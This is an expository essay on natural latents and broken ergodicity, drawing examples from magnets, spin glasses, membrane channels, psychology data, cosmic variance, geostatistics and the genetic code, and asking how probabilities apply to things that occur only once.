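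Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case using a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. They suppose that over T steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest is approximately ergodic. The conserved component should then be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later. T has to be long enough for the rest of the state to become nearly independent of its starting value, given the conserved component. If positions within a well took 5,000 steps to mix, moments 1,000 steps apart would share information about position as well as the label, so the label would no longer mediate between them.

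### Why lasting abstractions need broken ergodicity

A gear's shape plays the same role as the well. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a wooden chair, anyone can observe the chair's geometry at one time, and in a simple model the positions of its parts at widely separated times are independent given that geometry. One reader of their essay concluded, as a rule of thumb, that information usually dissipates quickly, so information that persists is evidence of an abstraction.

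A gear keeps its shape because its atoms do not explore all their possible arrangements, which is a failure of ergodicity. If they could do so in a day, we could learn nothing about the gear's shape on Wednesday from its shape on Monday. Suppose we set the probability of each arrangement to the share of time the atoms would spend in it over an unlimited history. Nearly all the probability would go to compact lumps of crystal, which have less surface than a gear, and almost none to anything with teeth. If we then treated Monday and Wednesday as independent draws from this distribution, the shapes on the two days would share no information for a latent to explain.

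A full ergodic substitution would therefore erase the abstractions that people care about most. We could keep them by tabulating pairs of nearby moments, as with the wells, but we would need a history in which the same steel had taken thousands of shapes, which nobody has. We have to stop averaging at some point, and which latents are useful depends on where we stop. For example, a mountain's shape is an excellent latent between this year and next year, but useless between now and 500 million years from now.

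Freezing shows an abstraction of this kind forming. Wentworth and Lorell consider a gas in a piston that cools until it solidifies. Temperature and pressure are then no longer the whole natural latent over its parts, because a rigid solid also has a position, an orientation and a lasting geometry. Atoms that once moved throughout the container now keep roughly the same neighbours.

### Magnets, glasses and spin glasses

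Below its critical temperature, most of the spins in an Ising magnet point the same way. To reverse them, a region of opposite spins must spread across the whole grid, and forming the boundaries around it takes energy. For a square grid whose edges join up, at a temperature 12 per cent below critical, Lars Onsager's exact solution implies that this energy barrier multiplies the waiting time for a reversal by about 10²⁰ if the grid is 100 sites wide and about 10¹⁹⁸ if it is 1,000 wide. *Topological spin freezing in frustrated quantum materials* (2026) describes the result as two separate subspaces, one for each direction, with ergodicity intact inside each.

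Someone who knows the law can still infer the unseen states from one trapped magnet, because the Ising model's symmetry supplies the mirror-image states, as it did for the model fitted to a single grid. But *Ergodicity breaking in frustrated disordered systems* (2015) points out that while broken symmetry always breaks ergodicity, ergodicity can also break without it. An observer who sees one component then has no mirror image from which to infer the rest.

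Window glass, for example, forms when a liquid cools too fast to crystallise and becomes so sluggish that its molecules jam in a disordered arrangement. Physicists disagree about whether the molecules would ever escape. *Numerical Detection of the Ergodicity Breaking in a Lattice Glass Model* (2014) reports a simulation that directly detected ergodicity breaking, but calls it highly controversial whether real glasses in a finite number of dimensions have such a transition. The dispute matters less for counting how often states occur, because a finite barrier that lasts for centuries restricts anyone's data as much as an infinite one. *On the polyamorphism of fullerite-based orientational glasses* describes glasses as systems whose properties depend on how long one observes them. Such a system may explore one basin of states thoroughly without ever leaving it, so time averages can be accurate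 for that basin.

A spin glass is typically a metal such as copper with a few magnetic atoms scattered through it at random. Some pairs of these atoms favour pointing the same way and others favour pointing opposite ways, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. In a magnet, theorists can select one ergodic component by adding a weak external field that favours it. *Ergodicity breaking in frustrated disordered systems* notes that no such field is available for spin glasses. According to *Topological spin freezing in frustrated quantum materials*, the states of a spin glass don't divide into well-defined ergodic components.

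In mean-field models, every spin interacts with every other. *Violation of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem in glassy systems* describes some whose components are separated by barriers that become infinite as the system grows. One number that characterises them is the probability that two independent copies of the same sample, with the same random couplings, are in the same component.

This probability is an average over samples. Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and colleagues showed in 1984 that its value for a single sample differs from the average however large the sample is. If the average is y, the variance between samples is y(1 − y)/3, so when the average is one half, individual samples typically differ from it by about 0.29. The energy per spin, by contrast, is nearly the same in every large sample, so measuring one sample is enough. Even an infinitely large sample gives only one draw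 from the distribution of the components' weights. Physicists still dispute whether real spin glasses in three dimensions behave like this.

The usual picture of broken ergodicity is a mountainous landscape of states with lakes in its valleys, where the water level represents the highest barrier the system can cross in the time available. Waiting longer raises the level and merges the lakes, so each new component contains the earlier ones. Stein and Newman tested this picture on a particle that hops among states with random barriers between them. The picture holds in one dimension, where the particle keeps returning to places it has already been.

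At low temperature in two or more dimensions, the particle moves on to a new component that doesn't contain the old one. Above eight dimensions, two particles that start far apart will probably explore regions with no states in common. Physical systems have state spaces with very many dimensions, so a longer record might only replace one unrepresentative region with another. Stein and Newman add that at any fixed temperature above zero, ordinary diffusion eventually takes over and ergodicity returns, but the time this takes grows without limit as the temperature falls. They leave open whether random landscapes are good models of real materials.

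### Testing for ergodicity in a cell membrane

One way to test whether a system explores all its possible states is to run two copies of it from different starting states. *Manifestation of Random First Order Transition theory in Wigner glasses* (2012) does this with simulated particles, averaging each particle's energy over time in both copies and comparing the results. The difference shrinks towards zero in a liquid as the run gets longer, but levels off in the glass because the two starting states don't mix in the time available.

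Agreement between copies is necessary for ergodicity but doesn't prove it. Two copies of the two-well system started at random will land in the same well half the time, and their averages will then agree. With ten copies, the chance that all of them land in the same well falls to 1 in 512.

In *Anomalous Diffusion and Weak Ergodicity Breaking of Kv2.1 Channels*, Weigel, Simon and colleagues ran a similar test in living cells. Kv2.1 is a protein channel that lets potassium ions through the cell's outer membrane. The researchers tracked individual channels as they drifted about the membrane and calculated how far they moved in two ways. The time average is one channel's mean squared displacement over all the intervals of a given length in its record. The ensemble average is the mean squared displacement of all the channels at a given time. The two agree if the motion is ergodic and the records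 are long enough.

Suppose half the channels are stuck for the whole recording and the other half move freely, with a mean squared displacement of 0.2 square micrometres in one second. The ensemble average is then 0.1, but each channel's own time average is either 0 or about 0.2.

Weigel and colleagues found that the real channels are not ergodic. In their best model, a molecule moves through a fractal, a maze with gaps and obstacles of every size, and rests for a random time between jumps. This kind of movement, called a *continuous time random walk*, breaks ergodicity if very long rests are common enough. If a rest lasts longer than t steps with probability 1/√t, then one in ten exceeds 100 steps, one in a hundred exceeds 10,000, and the average rest is infinite. The longest rest then takes up about 60 per cent of a record on average, however long the record is. Some molecules move far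 more than others, and their time averages never settle on a common value. Longer records also include longer rests, so quadrupling a record's length halves the average movement measured over a short interval. Physicists call this *weak* ergodicity breaking because no barrier puts any state permanently out of reach.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Tracking single Kv2.1 channels in live cells reveals anomalous subdiffusion*, in which the same group gave the cells drugs that break down actin, a protein that forms a network of filaments beneath the membrane. The channels' motion became ergodic again, so the earlier mismatch is unlikely to have been an artefact of the analysis. The group published the full study in 2011.

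Later work has refined the explanation. *Nonergodic dynamics in the plasma membrane of living cells* (2017) attributes the effect in human embryonic kidney cells to the immobilisation of channels at clathrin-coated pits, pockets through which the cell takes in material. *Ergodicity breaking on the neuronal surface emerges from random switching* traces the effect in nerve cells to channels that switch at random between states with different kinds of motion. In both cases, a channel's present state is an instance-level latent over nearby stretches of its record. We can learn how common each state is by counting the channels in it, but not by watching one channel that stays in the same state throughout.

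### One person over time and many people at once

Psychologists usually measure many people once and apply the results to individuals. Across people, for example, faster typists make fewer errors because they are more skilled, but any one person makes more errors when typing faster than usual. A count over people would therefore point to skill as the latent behind speed and errors, while a count over one person's afternoons would point to haste. Both counts are correct for the instances they cover, but neither can replace the other.

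Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared the two kinds of count in six existing data sets, five of moods and symptoms and one of heart activity. In one of them, 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. If the answers are put in a table with a column for each person and a row for each occasion, each column shows how one person's moods vary together over time, and each row shows how moods vary together between people.

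The correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.47 within people and 0.75 between them. For depressed mood and worry, the figures were 0.40 and 0.71. Agreement was much better in another data set, where the correlation between positive and negative feelings was −0.33 within people and −0.26 between them. Fisher and colleagues counted agreement in four of nine comparisons.

Their best-known claim is that variation within individuals was two to four times larger than variation within groups. Hamaker and Ryan (2019) objected to it in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, and the numbers support their objection. In the data set with 83 people, ratings of positive feeling had a standard deviation of 0.74 within people and 0.08 for groups, a ratio of 9.25. The 0.08 looks like the variation in the group's average from one occasion to the next,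 and the standard deviation of an average of 83 independent scores is √83, or about 9.1, times smaller than that of a single score. The ratio would therefore have been about nine even if the process had been perfectly ergodic.

The two-to-four figure comes from correlations but has the same problem. In the phone survey, the correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure had a standard deviation of 0.23 across people and 0.07 across occasions. The second number measures how stable the result is for the same 78 people, not how much those people differ. Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia (2019) framed the issue in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* as instability over time in one sample's estimates.

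The data still show that people differ. If a person with a true correlation of 0.47 answered 130 times, chance would put the estimate off by about 0.07, so a spread of 0.23 is about three times what chance would produce. The spread fell only to 0.22 when Fisher and colleagues corrected for the influence of each answer on the next. A 2023 review, *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, still repeats the disputed claim that variance was up to four times larger in individuals. Its other example is stronger. Fear and avoidance went together in every comparison between people, but a few individuals tended to approach the things they feared.

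Newer studies suggest that the problem is common. *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, by Speelman, Parker and colleagues, bases the claim in its title on a year of articles in three leading journals. In an analysis of brain scans from more than 4,000 children, summarised in Neuroscience News' *The Myth of the Average Brain*, individual children often showed patterns opposite to the group average, particularly those who struggled with self-control.

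Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), argue that inference from groups to individuals can work without full ergodicity if researchers control for the differences between people and the changes over time that break it. In the two-well system, copies that share a well have the same averages as one copy followed over time in that well, so we only need to control for the well's label. Psychologists are not given such a label, and Adolf and Fried accept that the inference may become meaningless if it requires too many controls.

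### Counting trapped systems

Trapped systems can still supply a distribution if there are many of them. Suppose we start 10,000 copies of the two-well system independently and watch each for 1,000 steps. About 5,000 will start in each well, give or take 50, and about ten of the 10,000 will end in the well they didn't start in. If we count each copy's first and last positions, the label has an entropy of 1 bit and a redundancy error of about 0.011 bits. The mediation error is also about 0.01 bits, because chance makes the counts uneven. The population provides the weights that Palmer's second level requires, which no single history of that length could. Counting gears works for the same reason, because the foundry fixed each gear's shape separately.

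But those weights depend on how the systems became trapped. Suppose the system leaves the left well nine times as readily as the right, so that over a long history it spends 90 per cent of its time in the right well. At a high temperature, it is almost equally likely to be on either side. If we cool 10,000 copies suddenly, which physicists call a *quench*, about half of them will be stuck in each well. Counting copies gives the left well a weight of 50 per cent, while a long history gives it 10 per cent. The label is a natural latent either way, but its entropy is 1 bit if we count copies and 0.47 bits if we use the long history.

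A history that all the copies share can bias the count more. If someone cools 10,000 magnets in a strong upward field, they will all point up, and the count will give "down" a frequency of zero. Spin glasses are especially prone to this problem. *Glassy dynamics in the HMF model* notes that their magnetisation depends strongly on their thermal history. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (2023) describes simulations of such models that started in random configurations and steadily lost energy. In some models, the later states seemed to keep a permanent memory of the start. Copies that start in the same configuration could then stay alike indefinitely, and 10,000 of them would provide little more information than one.

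The clerk's test of splitting the stock at random wouldn't reveal this, because both lots would have the same past. Comparing samples that cooled at different times or in different fields might reveal it. We can also erase a magnet's history by heating it above its critical temperature and cooling it again with no field. Over thousands of such cycles, it would end up magnetized in each direction about half the time. Repeatedly heating and cooling a block of spin glass would sample the components of that block, but in the mean-field models their weights differ from block to block, so we would also need many blocks. Melting a gear erases its history too, but its next shape depends on which mould the foundry uses.

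## What can be said of things that occur only once?

We can heat and cool a magnet repeatedly to collect more cases, but we can't repeat the universe or the origin of life. Such things still have frequencies, but useless ones. Suppose someone tosses a coin once, gets heads and melts the coin down. The share of heads is 1, so according to actual frequentism the coin's probability of heads was 1, no matter how the coin was bent. Philosophers call this the *problem of the single case*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radioactive atom that is the only one of its kind. In physics, its probability of decay is spread over all future times, but a frequentist has to assign all of it to the moment when the atom did decay.

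Having a few instances instead of one helps only a little. If probabilities are frequencies, a coin tossed twice can only have a probability of heads of 0, 1/2 or 1, and any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition. We can also treat 1,000 tosses as one trial of a larger experiment, whose actual result then has a probability of 1. For natural latents, a single instance gives a distribution with all its probability on one outcome, so every quantity passes both tests.

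Von Mises accepted that probabilities do not apply to single cases, and wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for one person. But he defined probability only for infinite sequences, so the phrase has no meaning for a million people either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

### Kinds of uniqueness

The observable universe has no similar instances, because it contains everything we could compare it with. The genetic code, the table by which cells translate DNA into proteins, has billions of instances, but nearly all of them are copies of one outcome. The Thames is unique only if we describe it in detail, since there are many other rivers.

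The river is the easiest case. No other river matches its course metre by metre, but if we record only its width and the length of its bends, it is one of thousands, and a count can show how the two are related. River bends tend to be about eleven channel widths long, so a river 100 metres wide usually has bends of about 1.1 km. Like a gear measured to a thousandth of a millimetre, the Thames is unique only when described so precisely, and rounding the measurements lets us count it with other rivers.

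Rounding doesn't stop us from talking about the Thames in particular. Suppose we have two aerial photographs, taken a year apart, of each of 1,024 rivers. Either photograph is enough to identify the river, so the river's identity is a natural latent over the pair, with an entropy of 10 bits, and "the Thames" is one of its values. The gears' serial numbers also met both conditions, but the river's identity passes a harder test. Someone given photographs of ten rivers that weren't in the table can pair them up by shape, whereas nobody could match the left and right halves of ten new gears from one mould.

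### What copies supply

To explain why people care more about some latents than others, Wentworth notes that one cat's genome is a latent over that cat's cells, while the features cats share are a latent over all cats. A latent that covers more of the world is more likely to matter to any given observer, though someone who lives with a particular cat has reason to learn about that cat. The example also shows how much we can learn by counting copies.

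We can read a cat's genome from any of its cells that has a nucleus, so we can check redundancy within one cat. We can also check mediation. If the records are the cells' DNA, then given the genome, only copying mistakes remain, and these are mostly unrelated in distant cells. But we can't learn from the cells which other genomes the cat might have had. The correlation between perfect copies is 1, so by the variance formula for the magnets, a billion cells have an effective sample size of one. The genome is a shared latent over the cells, and its entropy in the count is zero.

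To give a cat's genome some entropy, we need other cats. Suppose we take a liver cell and a skin cell from each of 1,000 cats, and look at a place in the DNA where half the cats have the letter A and half have G. (This ignores the fact that cells carry two copies of most chromosomes.) If the two cells were unrelated, their letters would match in about 500 cats. They match in all 1,000, so the cells share one bit at that place. If a million such places varied independently, the cells would share a million bits. But if we count whole genomes, each of the 1,000 appears once, so we measure only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The population therefore gives us good frequencies for single places, but not a distribution over genomes.

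The features common to all cats have one value for the whole species. Cats share these features largely because they inherited them from the same ancestors, so even the world's cats are partly copies of one another. To treat the features as a latent that varies, we would have to count other species too.

The genetic code is a purer case. It assigns one of 20 amino acids, or a signal to stop, to each of the 64 three-letter words of the genetic alphabet. There are 21⁶⁴, or about 4 × 10⁸⁴, possible tables, and nearly every known organism uses the same one, which biologists explain by common descent. Biologists have also found a couple of dozen variants. In our own mitochondria, the word UGA means the amino acid tryptophan instead of "stop". These variants differ from the standard table in only a few entries, so they are evidence about codes close to the standard one, not about what else might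 have arisen. The crabs that evolved from different ancestors are better evidence because each origin is a separate draw, whereas we know of only one origin for the genetic code.

### One sky

Cosmologists have worked out exactly how much a single instance can tell them about the probabilities behind the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Its temperature is 2.725 degrees above absolute zero and varies by about one part in 100,000 across the sky. Cosmologists describe these variations as a sum of standard patterns, much as a sound can be described as a sum of pure tones. The patterns come in groups numbered by l. Group l contains 2l + 1 patterns, with features about 180/l degrees across.

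The standard model doesn't predict the strength of any pattern. It treats the strengths in group l as independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero, and predicts the variance C_l, which cosmologists call the *power*. The obvious estimate of C_l is the average of the 2l + 1 squared strengths. The square of one such draw has a mean of C_l and a variance of 2C_l². The average of 2l + 1 squares therefore has a variance of 2C_l²/(2l + 1), and a relative error of

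√(2/(2l + 1)).

| l | Approximate angular scale | Independent patterns | Relative error from one sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3% |

This limit is called *cosmic variance*. A better telescope won't reduce it, because the sky has only five patterns at l = 2 and astronomers have already measured them. *The information content of galaxy surveys* (2014) notes that reducing it would require observing several universes.

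Satellites have found only about a fifth of the power that the standard model predicts at l = 2. If the model is right, five draws will give a fifth or less of the expected power about 4 per cent of the time. The low value could be a mild coincidence or a sign that something is wrong with the model, and there are no more patterns of that size to measure to find out which.

The number of patterns also affects whether the power can be a natural latent over them. If we split the 2,001 patterns at l = 1,000 into two halves, each half gives the power to within about 4.5 per cent, so redundancy roughly holds. At l = 2 there are only five patterns, so we have to split them into two and three, and the errors are 100 and 82 per cent. Even these figures assume that no direction in the sky is special, which lets us treat the five patterns as five instances of the same thing.

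### From many universes to many regions

Maps of galaxies offer more to count, because astronomers can compare one region of space with another. The theory, however, gives averages over an ensemble of possible universes. *Large-scale surveys and cosmic structure* notes that we have no evidence that the ensemble exists, and that even if it does, we observe only one member of it. *A practical guide to Basic Statistical Techniques for Data Analysis in Cosmology* (2007) calls the ensemble "quite fictitious". Cosmologists usually average over regions instead. *Lecture Notes in Cosmology* (2018) explains that points far enough apart are uncorrelated, so distant regions act like separate members of the ensemble.

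Cosmologists often call this assumption ergodicity, but *Statistical Cosmology with Quadratic Density Fields* argues that they need something closer to the *fair sample hypothesis*, because ergodicity concerns averages over an infinite region and astronomers have a finite one. In the version given by *Large-Scale Structure of the Universe and Cosmological Perturbation Theory*, the hypothesis is that well-separated parts of the observable universe are independent outcomes of one process, and that there are enough of them to reveal its probabilities. This holds in the simplest models of inflation, the very rapid expansion that many cosmologists think took place in the first moments of the universe. It can fail if space is connected in an unusual way, because light could then reach us from one region by two routes, and astronomers could unknowingly count that region as two distant ones.

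*Cosmic variance and ergodicity in finite systems with correlations* (Mukherjee and Räsänen, 2026) calculates how much an average over regions of our universe typically differs from an average over universes. The physicist Steven Weinberg had shown that if correlations fade quickly enough with distance, the difference shrinks as 1/R^(3/2), where R is the size of the region. The error is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the volume, as it is for master fields.

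Mukherjee and Räsänen show that this guarantee is of little use when R is no larger than the observable universe. They consider how strongly the density of matter at one point is correlated with the density at another. The absolute error hardly changes with the distance between the points, but the correlation shrinks, so the relative error grows. It is tiny for nearby points, reaches 1 per cent at about 300 million light years, and always exceeds 100 per cent beyond about 1.8 billion light years. The curvature of space has correlations on every scale we can observe, and the relative error for these rises from about 20 per cent at short distances to 90 per cent at the largest. The longest correlations are as wide as the region, so the region contains no independent patches to average over.

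Some cosmologists have suggested that observers elsewhere in the universe could help us overcome cosmic variance. Mukherjee and Räsänen reply that the usual error bars describe variation between universes, not between places in one universe. They calculate that if we could average views of the microwave background from points spread over a region about as large as the observable universe, the result would typically still differ from the average over universes by 10 to 100 per cent at angles larger than about 12 degrees.

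A more basic objection is that a share of regions is only a tally and need not be a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a class made up of its author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of them are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that the author has a probability of one half of being that short. The regions of the universe seem a better class because we think one process produced them all. That belief comes from a theory, though the regions can provide evidence for it. The objection is stronger for features of the universe as a whole. According to the entry, some cosmologists think it was a matter of chance whether the universe's overall geometry is open or closed, and no count of regions could give a frequency for that.

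### Matheron's ore deposit

Mining engineers have a similar problem on a smaller scale. An ore deposit is a single object with a fixed grade at every point, yet engineers model the grade as if it were random. Georges Matheron developed much of the theory behind this practice, known as geostatistics. According to Mines Paris' *Georges Matheron (1930-2000)*, his 1978 essay on probability grew out of long experience of modelling unique natural phenomena, and his methods have since spread to forestry, oceanography and other fields. In *Estimating and Choosing*, the English translation of that essay, Matheron (1989) proposes that a probabilistic model of a single object is legitimate as far as we can check its parameters on that object.

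Suppose a deposit is 1 km square, and engineers have drilled a hole every 50 metres, 441 in all. Their model has a mean grade and a *variogram*, which gives half the average squared difference in grade between two points a given distance apart. There are 840 pairs of neighbouring holes 50 metres apart, so they can check the variogram well at that distance. At the longest distance, about 1.4 km, there are only two pairs, each from opposite corners. At 5 km there are none, although the variogram's formula still gives a value.

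Even the mean grade has two meanings. It can be the average over this deposit, which the miners could find by digging it all up, or the average over every deposit that the same process might have produced. If grades have a correlation length of 300 metres, the formula for effective sample size gives roughly two independent samples in the whole square, so complete excavation would still leave the second average very uncertain. By Matheron's criterion, only the first average belongs in a claim about this deposit.

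Engineers can also check the model's probabilities by leaving out one hole, predicting its grade from its neighbours, comparing the prediction with the measurement, and repeating this for all 441 holes. If the model predicts a typical error of 0.3 grams per tonne and the actual errors are typically 0.6, the measurements from this one deposit show that the model is wrong. When engineers later dig up 100 blocks that each had a 90 per cent chance of being worth processing, about 90 should be. Each block occurs only once, but its probability comes from a rule that engineers apply many times within the deposit.

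*Kriging and epistemic uncertainty* warns against expecting too much from this. Kriging, the standard way of predicting grades from nearby samples, assumes that the data are enough to determine the model. But experts mostly judge the model by eye, and the data may not single one out. Suppose the grade rises from 1 gram per tonne in the west to 3 in the east. A model with a built-in slope and a model with a constant mean and very long correlations could both fit the holes and predict nearly the same grades between the holes. Yet their predictions would differ greatly for other deposits and for the ground beyond the eastern edge. Some geostatisticians have gone further than Matheron, arguing that the engineer only wants a definite average over a definite volume and can estimate it without any probabilities.

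### Testing claims about abstractions

We can apply the same criterion to claims about natural latents. Suppose a geologist divides the deposit into 100 blocks and says that a block's richness, rounded to the nearest gram, is a natural latent over its four quarters. Proportions among the actual blocks can refute this. For redundancy, she checks whether a single quarter usually reveals the richness of its block. For mediation, she checks whether the quarters vary independently of one another among blocks of equal richness.

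Suppose she says the richness of the whole deposit is a natural latent over its distant parts. She can check whether each part gives about the same estimate of the richness, and whether the remaining variations in distant parts are unrelated. But if she adds that the richness has an entropy of 3 bits, nothing in the deposit could show she is wrong, because the deposit has only one richness. On Matheron's criterion, she should leave that figure out or say which other deposits it refers to.

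The same applies to one cat. We can check its genome and how reliably each cell carries it, but a claim about the number of bits in the genome is a claim about other cats. The criterion is also a matter of degree, since one sky is enough to check the power of the microwave background at l = 1,000 but nearly useless at l = 2.

### What each way out adds

There are four main ways to give a unique object a distribution with some spread, and each adds something that a record of the object alone doesn't contain.

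| Way out | What it adds | Universe | Genetic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide it into parts | A division, and the assumption that one rule governs the parts | Works for small regions, fails for overall features | Works for patterns among the 64 entries |
| Place it in a wider class | A choice of class | No other members to observe | No second origin of life to observe |
| Rely on a dynamical theory | Laws, and usually weights for starting conditions | Inflation | Rival theories of how the code arose |
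| Treat the probability as a degree of belief | Someone's prior | A prior over universes | A prior over codes |

Dividing the object into parts adds the fewest assumptions, and we can check some of them. This helps even with the genetic code. If we sort the 64 codons by their first two letters, we get 16 groups of four. In every group of the standard table, the codon ending in U and the codon ending in C code for the same amino acid. We can find this regularity by counting within the one table, but the count doesn't tell us how likely the table as a whole was.

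Placing the object in a wider class requires deciding which things are of the same kind, which is the reference class problem again. People mostly agree on the class for the river and the cat, but the universe is the only member of its class.

A dynamical theory can supply probabilities for things that never happened. Inflation predicts that the strengths of the patterns in the microwave background should follow bell curves very closely, and cosmologists fit a few numbers to the one sky. The theory of radioactivity gives a probability of decay for a single radium atom, but physicists trust it because they have observed a great many other atoms, so it still relies on a wider class. Inflation relies partly on physics tested on other things and extended to conditions that nobody can reproduce.

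Karl Popper proposed that such single-case probabilities are *propensities*, or physical tendencies of a situation to produce certain outcomes. In long-run versions of this view, the tendency belongs to repeatable conditions and produces a frequency when they recur, so these versions are of little help with a universe that began once. Other versions assign a tendency to each particular occasion. Donald Gillies, who holds a long-run view, objects that nobody can test such claims and that they are "metaphysical rather than scientific".

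The entropy assigned to the genetic code depends on the theory of its origin. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that the code might be a frozen accident. On this view, many tables were possible, and one became fixed because any later change would have ruined too many proteins at once. Another view is that chemical attraction between amino acids and particular codons settled the table. If attraction settled every entry, the table's entropy would be close to zero, while on Crick's view it could be large. Either way, a count over living organisms gives one table almost everywhere. Chemists can look for the attractions in the laboratory, but those experiments add instances of molecules binding, not of a genetic code originating.

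A person can always form degrees of belief, but nothing makes two people share them. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls objective Bayesians, try to solve this by arguing that a person's evidence largely determines what her degrees of belief should be. Jon Williamson, for example, asks people to match their beliefs to the evidence and otherwise to spread them evenly over the basic outcomes. If this worked for unique things, Alice and Bob would agree without having repeated cases to count.

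Spreading belief evenly over the basic outcomes doesn't settle what those outcomes are. Suppose Alice and Bob know nothing about the genetic code except how it is written. Alice spreads her belief evenly over every table of 64 entries, which gives the code an entropy of 281 bits. Bob assumes that the third letter of each codon never matters, so his tables have only 16 entries and the entropy is 70 bits. The third letter sometimes does matter, so the actual code refutes Bob's assumption. But if he allows for a few exceptions, the code fits his view, and he and Alice still disagree by well over 100 bits.
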